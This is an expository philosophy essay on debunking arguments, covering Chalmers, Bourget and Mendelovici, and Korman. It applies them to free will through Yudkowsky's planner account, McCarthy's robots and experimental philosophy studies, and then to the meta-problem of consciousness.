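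His example is a belief about a table. A neuroscientist could explain the belief by describing brain activity, without using the word "table", and the same activity could occur in someone who was hallucinating. Her explanation is therefore descriptively and modally independent of tables. But if a table caused the activity, nothing is wrong with the belief. A physicist could also explain the belief by listing particles and forces, without mentioning a table, but some of those particles would make up the table.

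Chalmers calls an explanation of judgments about a thing topic-neutral if it doesn't mention the thing. As the table shows, such explanations are easy to give. The belief in socks could be explained in terms of cotton fibres and photons, and that wouldn't be a reason to doubt that socks exist. Chalmers thinks the second premise becomes plausible only if the explanation is also causally independent of X, and perhaps constitutively independent. The explanation of the mirage is independent of any lake in all four senses.

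This gives defenders of morality a possible reply to Harman and Street. If rightness is just a matter of what helps people flourish, as some philosophers hold, then an evolutionary story about flourishing is also about rightness, just as the physicist's story was about the table. Whether the argument debunks moral beliefs then depends on what moral facts are, which the evolutionary story can't settle.

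### The argument from coincidence

Chalmers also gives a version that replaces justification with coincidence. In general form:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about X that is independent of X.
2. If there is, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

This argument is bolder because its conclusion is that the intuitions are wrong, not merely that they lack support. It has the same problem with the word "independent". Someone could believe there is a table when there isn't one, but that doesn't make it a coincidence when she is right.

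The third premise also needs a defence, because coincidences do happen. Korman describes a teacher who looks at the roster for next term and finds that all thirty students are called Sam. That would be an enormous coincidence, but the roster is good evidence for it. Someone could likewise say that evolution happened to give people true moral beliefs, and that we can confirm this by checking which acts are right. The obvious objection is that we can only check which acts are right by consulting those same beliefs.

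The coincidence is less likely the more ways there were to be wrong. A twelve-hour clock can show 720 times, counting by the minute, so someone who learns that it stopped long ago should think its reading is almost certainly wrong. But someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin has an even chance of being right. Street's argument is more like the clock case, since she stresses how many moral outlooks are logically possible. A single intuition that something does or doesn't exist may be more like the coin toss, in which case the argument from coincidence gives little reason to think it false.

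### What the probabilities show

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, replace talk of explanations with a test about probability. Someone who believes p on the basis of some justification loses that justification if and only if she learns that it is no more likely to hold if p is true than if p is false. In their example, Carlos infers that Bob is a good student from Bob's A in Alice's class, then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A whether or not he was a good student, so the grade no longer supports Carlos's belief.

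The same test applies to an intuition. Suppose that p starts with a probability of 0.5, and that people have the intuition that p in 80% of cases where such a claim is true and 20% where it is false. The intuition is then four times likelier if p is true, and it raises the probability to 0.8:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose a psychologist discovers a mechanism that produces the intuition even when the claim is false, and does so more often than anyone thought. The intuition still occurs 80% of the time when the claim is true.

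| How often the intuition arises if p is false | Probability of p for someone who has the intuition |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.44 |

When the intuition is equally common whether p is true or false, the probability returns to 0.5 rather than falling to 0, because the intuition is then no evidence either way. In the second row, the mechanism removes most of the support but not all of it, which may be the most common result in practice. In the last row, the intuition is more common when p is false, so having it counts slightly against p. Philosophers say that such a discovery rebuts a belief, whereas one that only cancels its justification, as a debunking account does, undercuts it.

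The test also explains why some of the four kinds of independence are stronger reasons to drop a belief than others. If an explanation doesn't mention tables, we can't infer from that alone how often people believe in tables that aren't there. If it is modally independent of tables, we can infer that people could make this mistake, but they may make it very rarely. Causal and constitutive independence matter more because, when they hold, the belief is often no more likely when the thing is there than when it isn't.

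### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy, and debunking arguments can look like examples of it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists have since found much better ones.

Bourget and Mendelovici imagine a child, Gabby, in whom a random cosmic event causes an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, before she has heard of Gala apples. Later she sees plenty of them, all red, and then learns about the event. It is still the only cause of her belief, because nothing she saw could have strengthened or weakened it. But she is justified in holding the belief, since she would have been much less likely to see all those red apples if ripe Gala apples weren't red.

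The case shows that Chalmers's second premise is too strong. Gabby's belief has an explanation that is independent of apples in all four senses, yet she has good evidence for it. The premise is safer if we restrict it to beliefs with no other support. This restriction answers the charge of fallacy but narrows the argument. The narrower argument still threatens intuitions, because often the only support for an intuition is that people have it. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that debunkers usually target beliefs of this sort.

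Any further support for a belief must also be separate from the belief's original source. Some defenders of independent moral truths say that reflection can correct for evolution's influence, as a compass and a little steering correct for wind and tides. Street replies that people can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, which evolution has also shaped. Bourget and Mendelovici describe Wilma, whose belief that parents must care for their children evolved without regard to moral truth. She later meets a strong argument for it in a philosophy course, and they count her belief as justified. Street would presumably ask why the argument's premises appealed to Wilma. Gabby's case is easier because the cosmic event had no effect on what she saw.

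### Whether the argument proves too much

If the argument undermines moral beliefs, it may also undermine beliefs that hardly anyone wants to give up. On the simplest principle, you should drop a belief once you accept that the fact it is about doesn't help explain why you hold it. Korman notes that this would rule out believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, because tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused anything today.

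One repair is to allow a belief if something else explains both the belief and the fact. The laws of nature help cause tomorrow's sunrise, and they also helped cause the past sunrises that led people to expect it. But defenders of morality can use the same repair by saying that feeding children keeps them alive, which explains both why people evolved to think they should feed children and why they really should. The probability test handles the sunrise without any repair, because a long record of sunrises is more likely if the sun will also rise tomorrow than if it won't.

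Mathematics is a harder case because Platonists hold that numbers are abstract objects, which can't cause beliefs. One reply is that people couldn't easily have been wrong about simple arithmetic, because one plus one is two whatever else happens, and a belief so useful was unlikely to evolve differently. The probability test is awkward to apply here because nobody can say what people would believe if one plus one weren't two.

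It works better for a calculation that someone hasn't done yet. A person who wonders whether 391 is prime might then find that 17 times 23 is 391. If 391 were prime, she could have got that result only by making a mistake. This holds even though numbers don't cause anything. A sceptic will object that she is using arithmetic to defend arithmetic.

Perception seems safer, because eyes do interact with socks. But Korman (2017), in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, argues that natural selection need not have favoured accurate perception, because we can explain why beliefs about objects are useful without assuming that they are accurate. This applies even to tigers, though it seems useful to believe in a tiger only when there is one. Suppose, to adapt an example from his later survey, that atoms arranged like a tiger don't make up a single object. They would still look like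 a tiger and be just as dangerous.

This affects almost nothing a person needs to know about tigers. It casts doubt only on the further claim that the atoms make up one thing. Chalmers takes that claim for granted when he says that some of the physicist's particles are the table, so his example won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

Anyone who defends arithmetic or perception as a whole has to rely on some of the beliefs in dispute, since people check sums by doing other sums and check what they see by looking again. Defenders reply that if this is illegitimate, nobody can trust anything. This seems fair, but believers in independent moral truths can say the same. A debunking argument is more likely to succeed against a particular belief that people can check by other means, as the traveller can check whether there is a lake by walking towards it.

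### Unsupported beliefs and confused questions

Suppose a traveller sees what looks like a lake, then learns that the air that afternoon would have produced the same appearance whether or not a lake was there. Her sighting is then no evidence either way, so she should be as confident that there is a lake as she was before she looked. There may still be one, since a mirage can form in front of a real lake, and she needs to walk there or consult a map to find out. Yudkowsky's phrase "explained away" covers both the loss of her evidence and the absence of the lake, but explaining what she saw establishes only that she has lost her evidence.

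If the map shows no lake, the question "How deep is the lake?" needs no answer, because it presupposes that there is one. "Is there a lake?" was still a good question, and its answer is no. To dissolve a question, one has to show that what it presupposes is false or makes no sense. A debunking account can remove people's reasons for accepting the presupposition, but showing that they should reject it takes another argument.

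Joyce gives an example that combines an explanation of a belief with separate evidence against it. John judges that Sally is out to get him. If we learn that he would have thought so whatever Sally was doing, and we have separate grounds for thinking a plot unlikely, we can conclude that he is probably wrong. The separate grounds provide the whole case against a plot, but the explanation matters because, without it, John's suspicion is some evidence for one: he might have noticed something that everyone else missed. Suppose the other evidence makes a plot 10% likely, and suspicions like his are four times as common when there is one. His suspicion then raises the probability to about 31%. Learning that he would have suspected Sally whatever she was doing brings it back to 10%.

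Korman similarly says that debunking arguments can weaken people's reasons for resisting other arguments that there are no moral facts or no colours, though they can't establish these conclusions by themselves.

The question about the falling tree presupposes that there is a fact about whether it made a sound, beyond the vibrations and the fact that no one heard them. If Yudkowsky's account of the category network is right, Albert and Barry would feel that there was such a fact even if there weren't one, so their feeling is no evidence for it. But the reason to think there is no such fact is still that they both expect the same observations.

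## Free will: a planning process that makes several actions seem possible

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Many people feel this rules out free will. If the past settles what you will have for lunch, it seems you can't really choose between soup and a sandwich. Philosophers who think determinism and free will conflict are called incompatibilists, and those who think a determined choice can still be free are called compatibilists.

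In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky left readers to work out what mental process produces the free will debate. He gave his own answer a few months later in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), which is mostly about the word "could". Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table, but it is hard to say what arrangement of matter would make it true that there could have been four. Yudkowsky asks readers to explain "could" without using "can", "possible", "able" or "choose", and then does so himself by describing a computer program.

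### Reachable states

The program is a planner, one of the oldest kinds of artificial intelligence. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another, and it searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In the version Yudkowsky describes, the planner keeps a list of reachable states and adds each state when it finds a way to get there. It has a plan once the goal is on the list. For example, a driver in San Jose who knows the way to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can mark both cities as reachable.

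You can put San Francisco on the list without driving there, just by noting that you could go if it turned out to be useful. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains run a planning process like this by instinct, and that the feeling "I could go there any time I wanted" is how the label "reachable" feels from the inside.

A planner can work out that it can break a window from the fact that it can throw a rock and the rock would break the window. But there is no earlier step from which it could work out that it can throw the rock. It has to label its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search.

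A planner also saves effort by ruling things out. Yudkowsky's example is a puzzle about covering a board with dominoes. If you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, every domino covers one of each, so nobody can cover a board that has more grey squares than yellow ones. Once you notice this, you can stop trying arrangements. Learning that something is physically impossible is likewise a reason to stop considering it. For example, no set of gears can keep itself turning and also drive a car, so an inventor who wants to do without petrol should look at batteries instead.

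### A planner with two actions

Suppose a woman is standing at a bus stop in the rain and is due at work at nine. If she waits for the bus, she will arrive dry at 9:20. If she walks, she will arrive wet at 9:00. She would rather be punctual than dry. A planner could make her decision like this:

| Step | What the planner works out | Does it know its output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting and walking are both reachable | No |
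| 2 | Suppose the output is "wait": at work at 9:20, dry | No |
| 3 | Suppose the output is "walk": at work at 9:00, wet | No |
| 4 | 9:00 and wet ranks above 9:20 and dry | No |
| 5 | The output is "walk" | Yes |

The thought "I could do either" arises after step 3, when both actions and both results are labeled "reachable" and nothing yet marks the action she will choose. Yudkowsky takes being reachable in this sense to be the proper meaning of "could" in "I could do X or Y". The planner can't skip this step, because to determine that walking is better it must compute what would happen if she waited, even though she won't.

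A friend who knew the timetable and how much she hates being late could have predicted at step 1 that she would walk. He would be right that she was never going to wait, but she could still have waited in the sense that she would get to work dry at 9:20 if she chose to wait. In Yudkowsky's own example, a man who isn't suicidal stands near a cliff. He could jump if he wanted to, but it may be physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never choose it.

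The output also depends on what she wants. If she cared more about staying dry, the first three steps would be the same, but the ranking at step 4 would be reversed and she would wait.

### Why determinism sounds like a threat

Suppose someone tells the woman, just after step 3, that the universe is deterministic. Yudkowsky thinks people translate this into "All actions except one are impossible." Since a planner drops whatever is impossible, this sounds like an instruction to cross out an action she is still considering. But she can find out which one only by finishing the comparison, and for that she needs both actions on the list.

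According to Yudkowsky, the conflict comes from mind projection. The woman's brain draws up a list of options, but to her it seems like a fork in the world itself. She can be unsure what she will do even if physics already determines it. Indeterminism wouldn't help her either, since a random decision would hardly be under her control.

The word "could" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. If you say you could have a heart attack at any time, you mean that there is some probability of it, not that you could have one whenever you wanted. Both meanings usually apply to actions, because people give some probability to any action they are still considering. But someone who goes from "I could wait if I wanted to" to "there is a real chance that I will wait, given everything about the past" has made a claim that is incompatible with determinism.

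In the seventeenth century, Spinoza wrote that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions and ignorant of the causes. Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, objects that modern versions of this explanation explain too much. If the lights went out and you didn't see what caused it, you wouldn't conclude that nothing had. So we still need to explain why ignorance of causes has this effect only with choices. The planner account can do that because a planner marks only its own actions as reachable without first working out how to reach them.

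Kissel's own explanation is that people feel their reasons favour an option without compelling them to take it. A diner choosing among three wholesome dishes has a reason to pick each, and no reason settles the matter. She then mistakenly infers that nothing else settles it either. This fits the diner well, but it seems to fit the cliff less well, where your reasons are about as one-sided as they could be and you still feel that you could jump. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a different explanation again, in which people picture an agent as inherently unpredictable.)

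### A chooser beyond one's motives

In a sequel, *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky addresses the related intuition that people have a faculty of choice beyond any particular desire or reason. He asks why they would feel that they are more than the sum of their impulses.

The bus stop example suggests one answer. When the woman imagines waiting, she imagines overruling her wish to be punctual, and when she imagines walking, she imagines overruling her wish to stay dry. Because she overrules each motive in one imagined future or the other, she could naturally conclude that she stands apart from all her motives and chooses between them. But the planner contains no such extra chooser. In step 4 it only ranks the results by what she cares about. Either motive can lose to the other, but it doesn't follow that she could choose against both at once. If she walked off in the wrong direction to prove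 that she could, she would be acting on a new motive, the wish to prove it.

### McCarthy's robots

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had already described much of this in a 1969 paper with Patrick Hayes. McCarthy (2000) revised the idea in a paper on free will for robots. The paper's motto is "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

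To find out what a machine can do, McCarthy imagines disconnecting the wires that carry its signals to the rest of the world and feeding other signals into them. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would bring it about, regardless of what the machine would actually have sent.

In a slightly simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0 and at each step adds the signal from machine A and twice the signal from machine B. At the first step, the rules make A send 2 and B send 0, so the counter goes to 2. It never goes down, so it will never show 1. If A had sent 1, the counter would have shown 1, so A can make it show 1 but won't. B can't, because A's signal takes the counter past 1 whatever B sends. "Won't" and "can't" therefore differ in an exact way, even though the whole system is deterministic.

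McCarthy thinks a robot that reasons about what to do should use this notion of "can", because it hasn't computed in advance what it will do. He also distinguishes having choices from knowing about them. A typical chess program goes through its legal moves and scores each one, but a human player can also think about her moves as a set and notice that she has very few good ones. The feeling of freedom that Yudkowsky wants to explain requires some knowledge of one's choices.

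The definition gives different answers depending on where one disconnects the wires. If McCarthy makes the break at a person's joints, she can run at top speed for an hour, because some series of joint movements would produce that run. If he makes it where nerve signals enter the muscles, her muscles would tire too soon for that, but she can ride a unicycle without having learned. With either break, she can also dial a secret telephone number that she doesn't know. She can't if he makes the break further in, where she makes decisions. McCarthy concludes that there is no single best notion of "can" and that people use several. Yudkowsky's label "reachable" must therefore also cover several judgments, depending on what the planner counts as a basic action.

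### Knowing what one will do

Yudkowsky says that the process's output can't be available to it until it has finished. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a LessWrong post, tries to prove this. If a decision program contained a part that predicted its choice, someone could build the program to do the opposite of whatever the part predicted, so no such part can be right about every program. The post's author no longer endorses the post, and a commenter pointed out that many particular programs are easy to predict. The planner account needs only McCarthy's weaker claim that the program hasn't yet computed its choice.

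But people sometimes feel that they could do something even when they know they won't, as at the cliff. They also say afterwards that they could have done otherwise, when they know what they did. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests why this second feeling might need its own explanation. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program through rewards and penalties. The paper argues that an agent has to think it could have acted differently in order to learn from a past action, but not in order to do simple planning, where the action is still to come. If the woman arrives soaked and wonders whether walking was a mistake, she has to imagine deciding differently that same morning.

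*Solution to the free will homework problem* describes a local reading group's attempt at Yudkowsky's exercise, which began with questions about the past, such as "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast?" The group's algorithm searches for a history that branches off from the real one and ends with a different breakfast. A history counts as possible if it is consistent with everything the person asking knows, except what she knows only because that history didn't happen. The group also assumes that the part of her mind doing the search doesn't have exact information about how she makes decisions. The search therefore can't rule out a history in which she decided on toast, so the answer is yes.

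The group doubted that people really think this way, since they had tried the algorithm on very few examples. They hadn't worked out how to handle the question "Could you have burned all that money instead of spending it?" A person may be sure she would never burn her money, even if she knows little about how she makes decisions, so the algorithm seems to answer no. But most people would accept the thought "I can burn this money if I want to." Yudkowsky's planner produces that thought easily, because burning banknotes is as much within reach as spending them. The planner therefore handles the money example better than the group's algorithm does, though it is worse at handling the past.

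Both rely on supposing that a person does something she doesn't do, which is harder to make precise than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), on agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses a program that must choose between five dollars and ten and can prove things about its own code. Suppose it proves that it will take the five. In standard logic, an "if" statement whose first half is false is true, so the program can also prove that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing. It may then take the five because of that proof. The problem doesn't arise at the bus stop, because whoever wrote the table supplied the results of waiting and walking from outside. *Embedded Agency* adds that calling such suppositions subjective or inventions of the agent "doesn't dissolve the mystery".

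One step of the walkthrough is therefore still confusing by Yudkowsky's standard. This matters less for explaining the feeling of freedom than for building a reliable agent. People can't prove theorems about their own brains, and a simple planner is enough to produce the label "reachable".

### Abstract and concrete cases

This account is a proposal about how people think, and it can be compared with experiments. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. In Universe B, they completely cause everything except human decisions, so a woman there who chose French fries could have chosen something else given exactly the same past. More than 90% of the students said Universe B was more like ours.

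The planner account predicts that people will make an exception for decisions. An earlier experiment by Nichols fits this prediction. Children and adults were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil, given everything that came before, than that a girl had to steal a candy bar. The Utah students, however, had only two universes to choose from, so we can't tell whether they would have made the exception without prompting.

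Nichols and Knobe then gave different groups of students different questions about responsibility in Universe A:

| Question | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Is it possible for a person to be fully morally responsible for their actions? | 14% |
| Bill stabs his wife and children to death to be with his secretary. Is it possible that he is fully morally responsible? | 50% |
| Bill sets a fire that kills his wife and three children, for the same reason (a longer story). Is he fully morally responsible? | 72% |

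Knobe has pointed out that these answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A is responsible for anything, Bill isn't responsible for killing his family. Nichols and Knobe think most people have an incompatibilist theory and apply it when thinking abstractly, but that a vivid crime provokes an emotional reaction that can override it.

The planner account can explain the abstract answer if we add that people hold someone responsible only when he could have done otherwise. It doesn't explain the effect of the murders, because determinism rules out the alternatives equally in all three questions.

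### Bypassed decisions and intruding chances

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray explain the abstract answer differently. In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will* and *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2012), they argue that many people take determinism to mean that a person's beliefs, desires and decisions make no difference to what she does. They call this bypassing. Bypassing doesn't follow from determinism. In the bus stop example, a change in the woman's preferences would have changed what she did. They report that the vast majority of participants who understand determinism think it is compatible with free will.

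An experiment that Nahmias published with three colleagues in 2005 seems to support them. Participants read a story about a supercomputer that works out, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank at a certain time. Of these participants, 76% said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% said he was to blame.

Many later studies have also found that people give the bypassing answer. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, reports that people say a computer's output in a deterministic universe would still depend on its data and code, but deny that a person's actions would depend on her beliefs and values. They also say that someone in that universe could crave ice cream and give in, but couldn't crave it and resist. Knobe takes these answers to show that people really do believe determinism would wreck ordinary human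 action, and he thinks researchers shouldn't keep rewording their stories until the belief goes away.

The planner account partly explains the belief. If determinism seems to leave only one option, there is nothing to compare, so it seems that comparing can't make a difference. Resisting a craving usually requires a comparison, whereas giving in doesn't. But the account doesn't predict the answer about computers, because a chess program also compares moves before choosing one. To predict it, the account would have to add that people imagine themselves in another person's position but not in a computer's. Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan, in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015), found in five studies that people generally distinguish determinism from fatalism, the view that something will happen whatever anybody does. So we shouldn't assume that everyone who hears about determinism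 makes the same simple mistake.

Thomas Nadelhoffer, who helped run the supercomputer experiment, later doubted what it showed. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) suspected that people who called Jeremy free had left determinism out when they imagined the story. They analysed answers from 1,296 Americans, each of whom read one of twelve stories. Each story had either the supercomputer or a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and always runs the same way, and was about either a person or a robot. In the versions with a specific action, the character either robbed a bank or saved a child.

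The analysis excluded participants who misidentified what the story stipulated, but many of the rest still left room for a different outcome. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the character was to do something different, 50% answered above zero for the specific stories and 64% for the abstract ones. These participants were also more inclined to say that the character had free will, especially when the character was human. Nadelhoffer and his colleagues call this "intrusion" because people bring their belief that human choices are undetermined into a story that says otherwise. They conclude that answers to these stories aren't reliable evidence that people find free will compatible with determinism. If so, some people mistakenly read too much into determinism and others too little.

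Some of the evidence for intrusion is weaker than it looks. The bottom of the scale was labelled "very unlikely", not "impossible", so a participant who answered 3 may not have been denying determinism. The researchers also counted agreement that Jeremy had the ability to change his mind as intrusion. But a planner could have that ability in a deterministic world, in the sense that it would choose differently if it ranked the results differently. It is harder to reconcile determinism with the statement that there was at least a slight chance Jeremy wouldn't rob the bank as predicted, and the answers to that statement followed a similar pattern. Agreeing with it fits the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, which is treating what someone could do if he wanted as something that has some chance of happening.

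In a comment on Knobe's post, Sam Murray reports a study in which a fair number of participants agreed both that a person would do something "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even with the same past and laws of nature. Murray suspects that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do. A planner that marked one action as both reachable and ruled out would produce such a conflict, but this isn't strong support for the account, because the account would also fit either answer alone.

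### The experience of willing

The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied a different feeling, that of having done something oneself. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he argued that people infer they caused an action when the thought of it comes just before, matches what happens, and has no obvious rival as a cause. If you always happened to think of a branch moving just before the wind moved it, you might come to feel that you were moving it.

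In an experiment Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, a participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a computer cursor over a board of small pictures. On some trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. People can also cause a movement without feeling that they intended it. In the nineteenth century, people at séances sincerely believed that spirits were moving the table under their hands, but Michael Faraday put instruments between the hands and the table and found that the hands were pushing it.

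Wegner concluded that the feeling of willing is always an inference, and that unconscious processes cause both the action and the thought before it. His experiments support the claim about inference better than the claim about causes. People can be fooled about what they did, but this doesn't show that their thoughts usually play no part in causing their actions.

The planner account doesn't explain this feeling, because it is about the options people have before they act, and Wegner's theory doesn't explain why the woman at the bus stop feels that she could wait. A full account of the belief in free will would probably need both.

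### Whether this is only compatibilism

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay told him that his position was almost exactly classical compatibilism. Classical compatibilists hold that a person could have acted differently if she would have done so had she chosen to. Yudkowsky's phrase "if I wanted" expresses the same kind of condition, and McCarthy calls himself a compatibilist.

The usual objection is that this only moves the question back a step. A man might be so terrified of dogs that he can't bring himself to want to stroke one. He would stroke the dog if he wanted to, so on the classical definition he could, but most people would say that he couldn't. A commenter on the reading group's solution put the general point as a question, "Could I have wanted X?" People who aren't philosophers also seem to care about the difference between being able to do otherwise if one wanted and being able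 to do otherwise with the past just as it was. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that participants' intuitions largely favoured incompatibilism once the researchers drew their attention to this difference.

Incompatibilists also have an argument that doesn't depend on such intuitions. If determinism is true, what the woman does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. She can't change either, so it seems she can't do otherwise. Compatibilists have usually answered by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the sense the argument needs. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that several recent compatibilist theories, including one influenced by psychology and decision theory, still have to deny this. McCarthy's disconnected wires illustrate the difficulty, because he has to break a link in the chain of causes to imagine the machine sending a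 different signal after the same past. That is harmless in planning, where the aim is only to learn what each signal would lead to, but a philosopher who says the woman really was able to wait has to defend it.

So the objection is fair if we take the planner account as a defence of free will. But unlike classical compatibilism, the account also explains, at least in outline, why people argue about free will and why so many find a compatibilist definition of "could" unsatisfying. That explanation could be right even if incompatibilists are right about free will.

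### Explained or explained away

Researchers with similar views of the mind disagree about whether free will exists. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) define free will as the ability to violate physics and conclude that nobody has it, but they also say that a deterministic robot could "rightly" believe in its own free will. The philosopher Christian List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that free will is real because our best explanations of human behaviour require agents who have alternatives. He compares this to physicists' reasons for believing in particles and forces. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky denied that choice is an illusion, saying that a deterministic process makes choices just as a calculator adds numbers.

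Much of this disagreement is about which belief "free will" refers to. The woman believes that she would get to work dry if she waited, and that what she does depends on what she prefers. Both beliefs are true, and the planner account explains them the way an account of eyesight explains a belief about socks. She may also believe that she might wait even if the past and her brain were exactly as they are. If the planner account is right, she would feel this just as much in a deterministic world as in any other, so the feeling is no evidence that this last belief is true. Explaining the feeling doesn't show that the belief is false either, since whether the world is deterministic is a question for physics.

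The walkthrough also doesn't settle whether Bill deserves to be punished. Someone might accept every step, agree that Bill's decision came from his own desires, and still ask whether it is fair to blame him for desires that past events caused. That question is about what people deserve, and explaining the word "could" doesn't show that it rests on a confusion.

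## Consciousness: explaining why it seems hard to explain

Someone who accepts the planner account of choice might still wonder why choosing feels like anything. This is a case of the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience. Even if neuroscientists explained everything the brain does, including how it learns, remembers and produces speech, it seems they could still ask why all this doesn't happen without experience.

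"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A thing has it if there is something it is like to be that thing, which most people think is true of cats but not of rocks.

Chalmers, who named the hard problem in the 1990s, has since asked philosophers and scientists to work on what he calls the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. This is a little narrower than Yudkowsky's question of why people think they are conscious, because a person can be sure she is in pain without finding pain puzzling.

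### Problem intuitions

Chalmers uses the term "problem intuition" for the judgment that consciousness poses a special problem, or for a disposition to judge so. He treats four classes as central:

- Explanatory intuitions: there is a gap between brain processes and experience, and explaining how people behave would not close it.
- Metaphysical intuitions: consciousness is not physical, or it is one of the basic ingredients of the world.
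- Knowledge intuitions: people learn things from having an experience that they couldn't learn in any other way, and can hardly know what it is like to be a bat.
- Modal intuitions, which are about what is possible: someone else might see green where you see red, or a creature might behave just like you and experience nothing.

The best-known example of a knowledge intuition comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. The usual example of a modal intuition is the philosopher's zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience.

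Reporting these intuitions is a kind of behaviour, so if brain mechanisms explain human behaviour in general, they explain these reports too. Chalmers therefore counts the meta-problem among what he calls the easy problems, along with explaining memory and speech. These problems are easy only in the sense that scientists know what kind of answer they are looking for, namely a mechanism that performs the function.

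The explanation has to be topic-neutral, so it can't mention consciousness or anything equivalent, such as subjective awareness. Saying that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is puzzling doesn't help, because completing that explanation would require explaining consciousness first, which is the hard problem. Yudkowsky had a similar objection to "I think I have free will because I have it."

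The same rule applies to how the intuitions are described. Chalmers thinks only a conscious being can have beliefs that are really about consciousness. So he asks only why people judge that they have special first-person knowledge of something, X, and that X is hard to explain in physical terms. Even a zombie might make that judgment.

### Models of oneself

Most proposed solutions start from the fact that a brain has to keep track of its own states as well as the world. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that reports what it sees. If you ask why it thinks there is a green ball ahead, it can answer that it is seeing something green. If you then ask why it thinks it is seeing something green, it can give no further reason, because it has no access to the machinery that put it in that state. Chalmers thinks such a robot would naturally treat its own states as things it knows directly.

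The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a more specific proposal, the attention schema theory. In attention, the brain strengthens some signals and weakens others. Graziano thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of this process, much as it keeps a rough model of the body to help it move. The model leaves out the neurons and the competing signals, and represents attention to an apple simply as being aware of the apple. A person who relies on the model will sincerely report this awareness and will find no mechanism behind it. Graziano has suggested that there may then be no hard problem left, though he resists the label "illusionist".

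Chalmers tests such proposals by asking whether they would also make beliefs seem mysterious. People keep track of their beliefs too: a woman who believes that Canberra is in Australia can report this at once, though introspection doesn't show her the neurons that store the belief. But few people find such a belief puzzling in the way pain is, so a simplified self-model can't be the whole explanation. Graziano sometimes says that the model describes awareness as "ethereal", but Chalmers complains that Graziano doesn't really explain why it would.

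Chalmers also doubts that attention is the right process. People seem to be aware of many things they aren't attending to, so he would say the brain models perception, or mental representation in general.

David Armstrong, an Australian materialist, tried to explain why consciousness seems non-physical by analogy with a stage trick. A cloth hides a woman's head, and the audience, failing to see a head, seems to see a woman without one. Armstrong thought that people similarly fail to perceive that their experiences are brain processes, and come to think they perceive that these experiences are not brain processes.

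But people don't usually make the audience's mistake. If a tall man stands in front of a woman and hides her head, nobody thinks she is headless. Chalmers makes the same point about his computer. He may have no idea how it carries out its processes, but they don't seem non-physical to him. Armstrong still needs to explain why people go from not noticing that experience is physical to thinking that it isn't.

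### Special concepts of experience

Other materialists explain the apparent difficulty by looking at the concepts people use. You can think about pain by remembering how it feels or by describing what happens in the nervous system. Even if both thoughts are about the same state, you can't get from one concept to the other by reasoning alone. Thomas Nagel suggested that people imagine a brain process by picturing it from outside, and imagine an experience by putting themselves into a state that resembles it. Because these are separate acts of imagination, people can easily imagine the brain process without the experience, and so imagine a zombie.

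Chalmers replies that concepts of belief are just as unconnected to concepts of neurons, but beliefs puzzle people less. Other versions of the proposal compare concepts of experience with the ability to recognise a type of cactus without knowing any botany. But people who recognise cacti this way don't conclude that a cactus is more than a physical thing.

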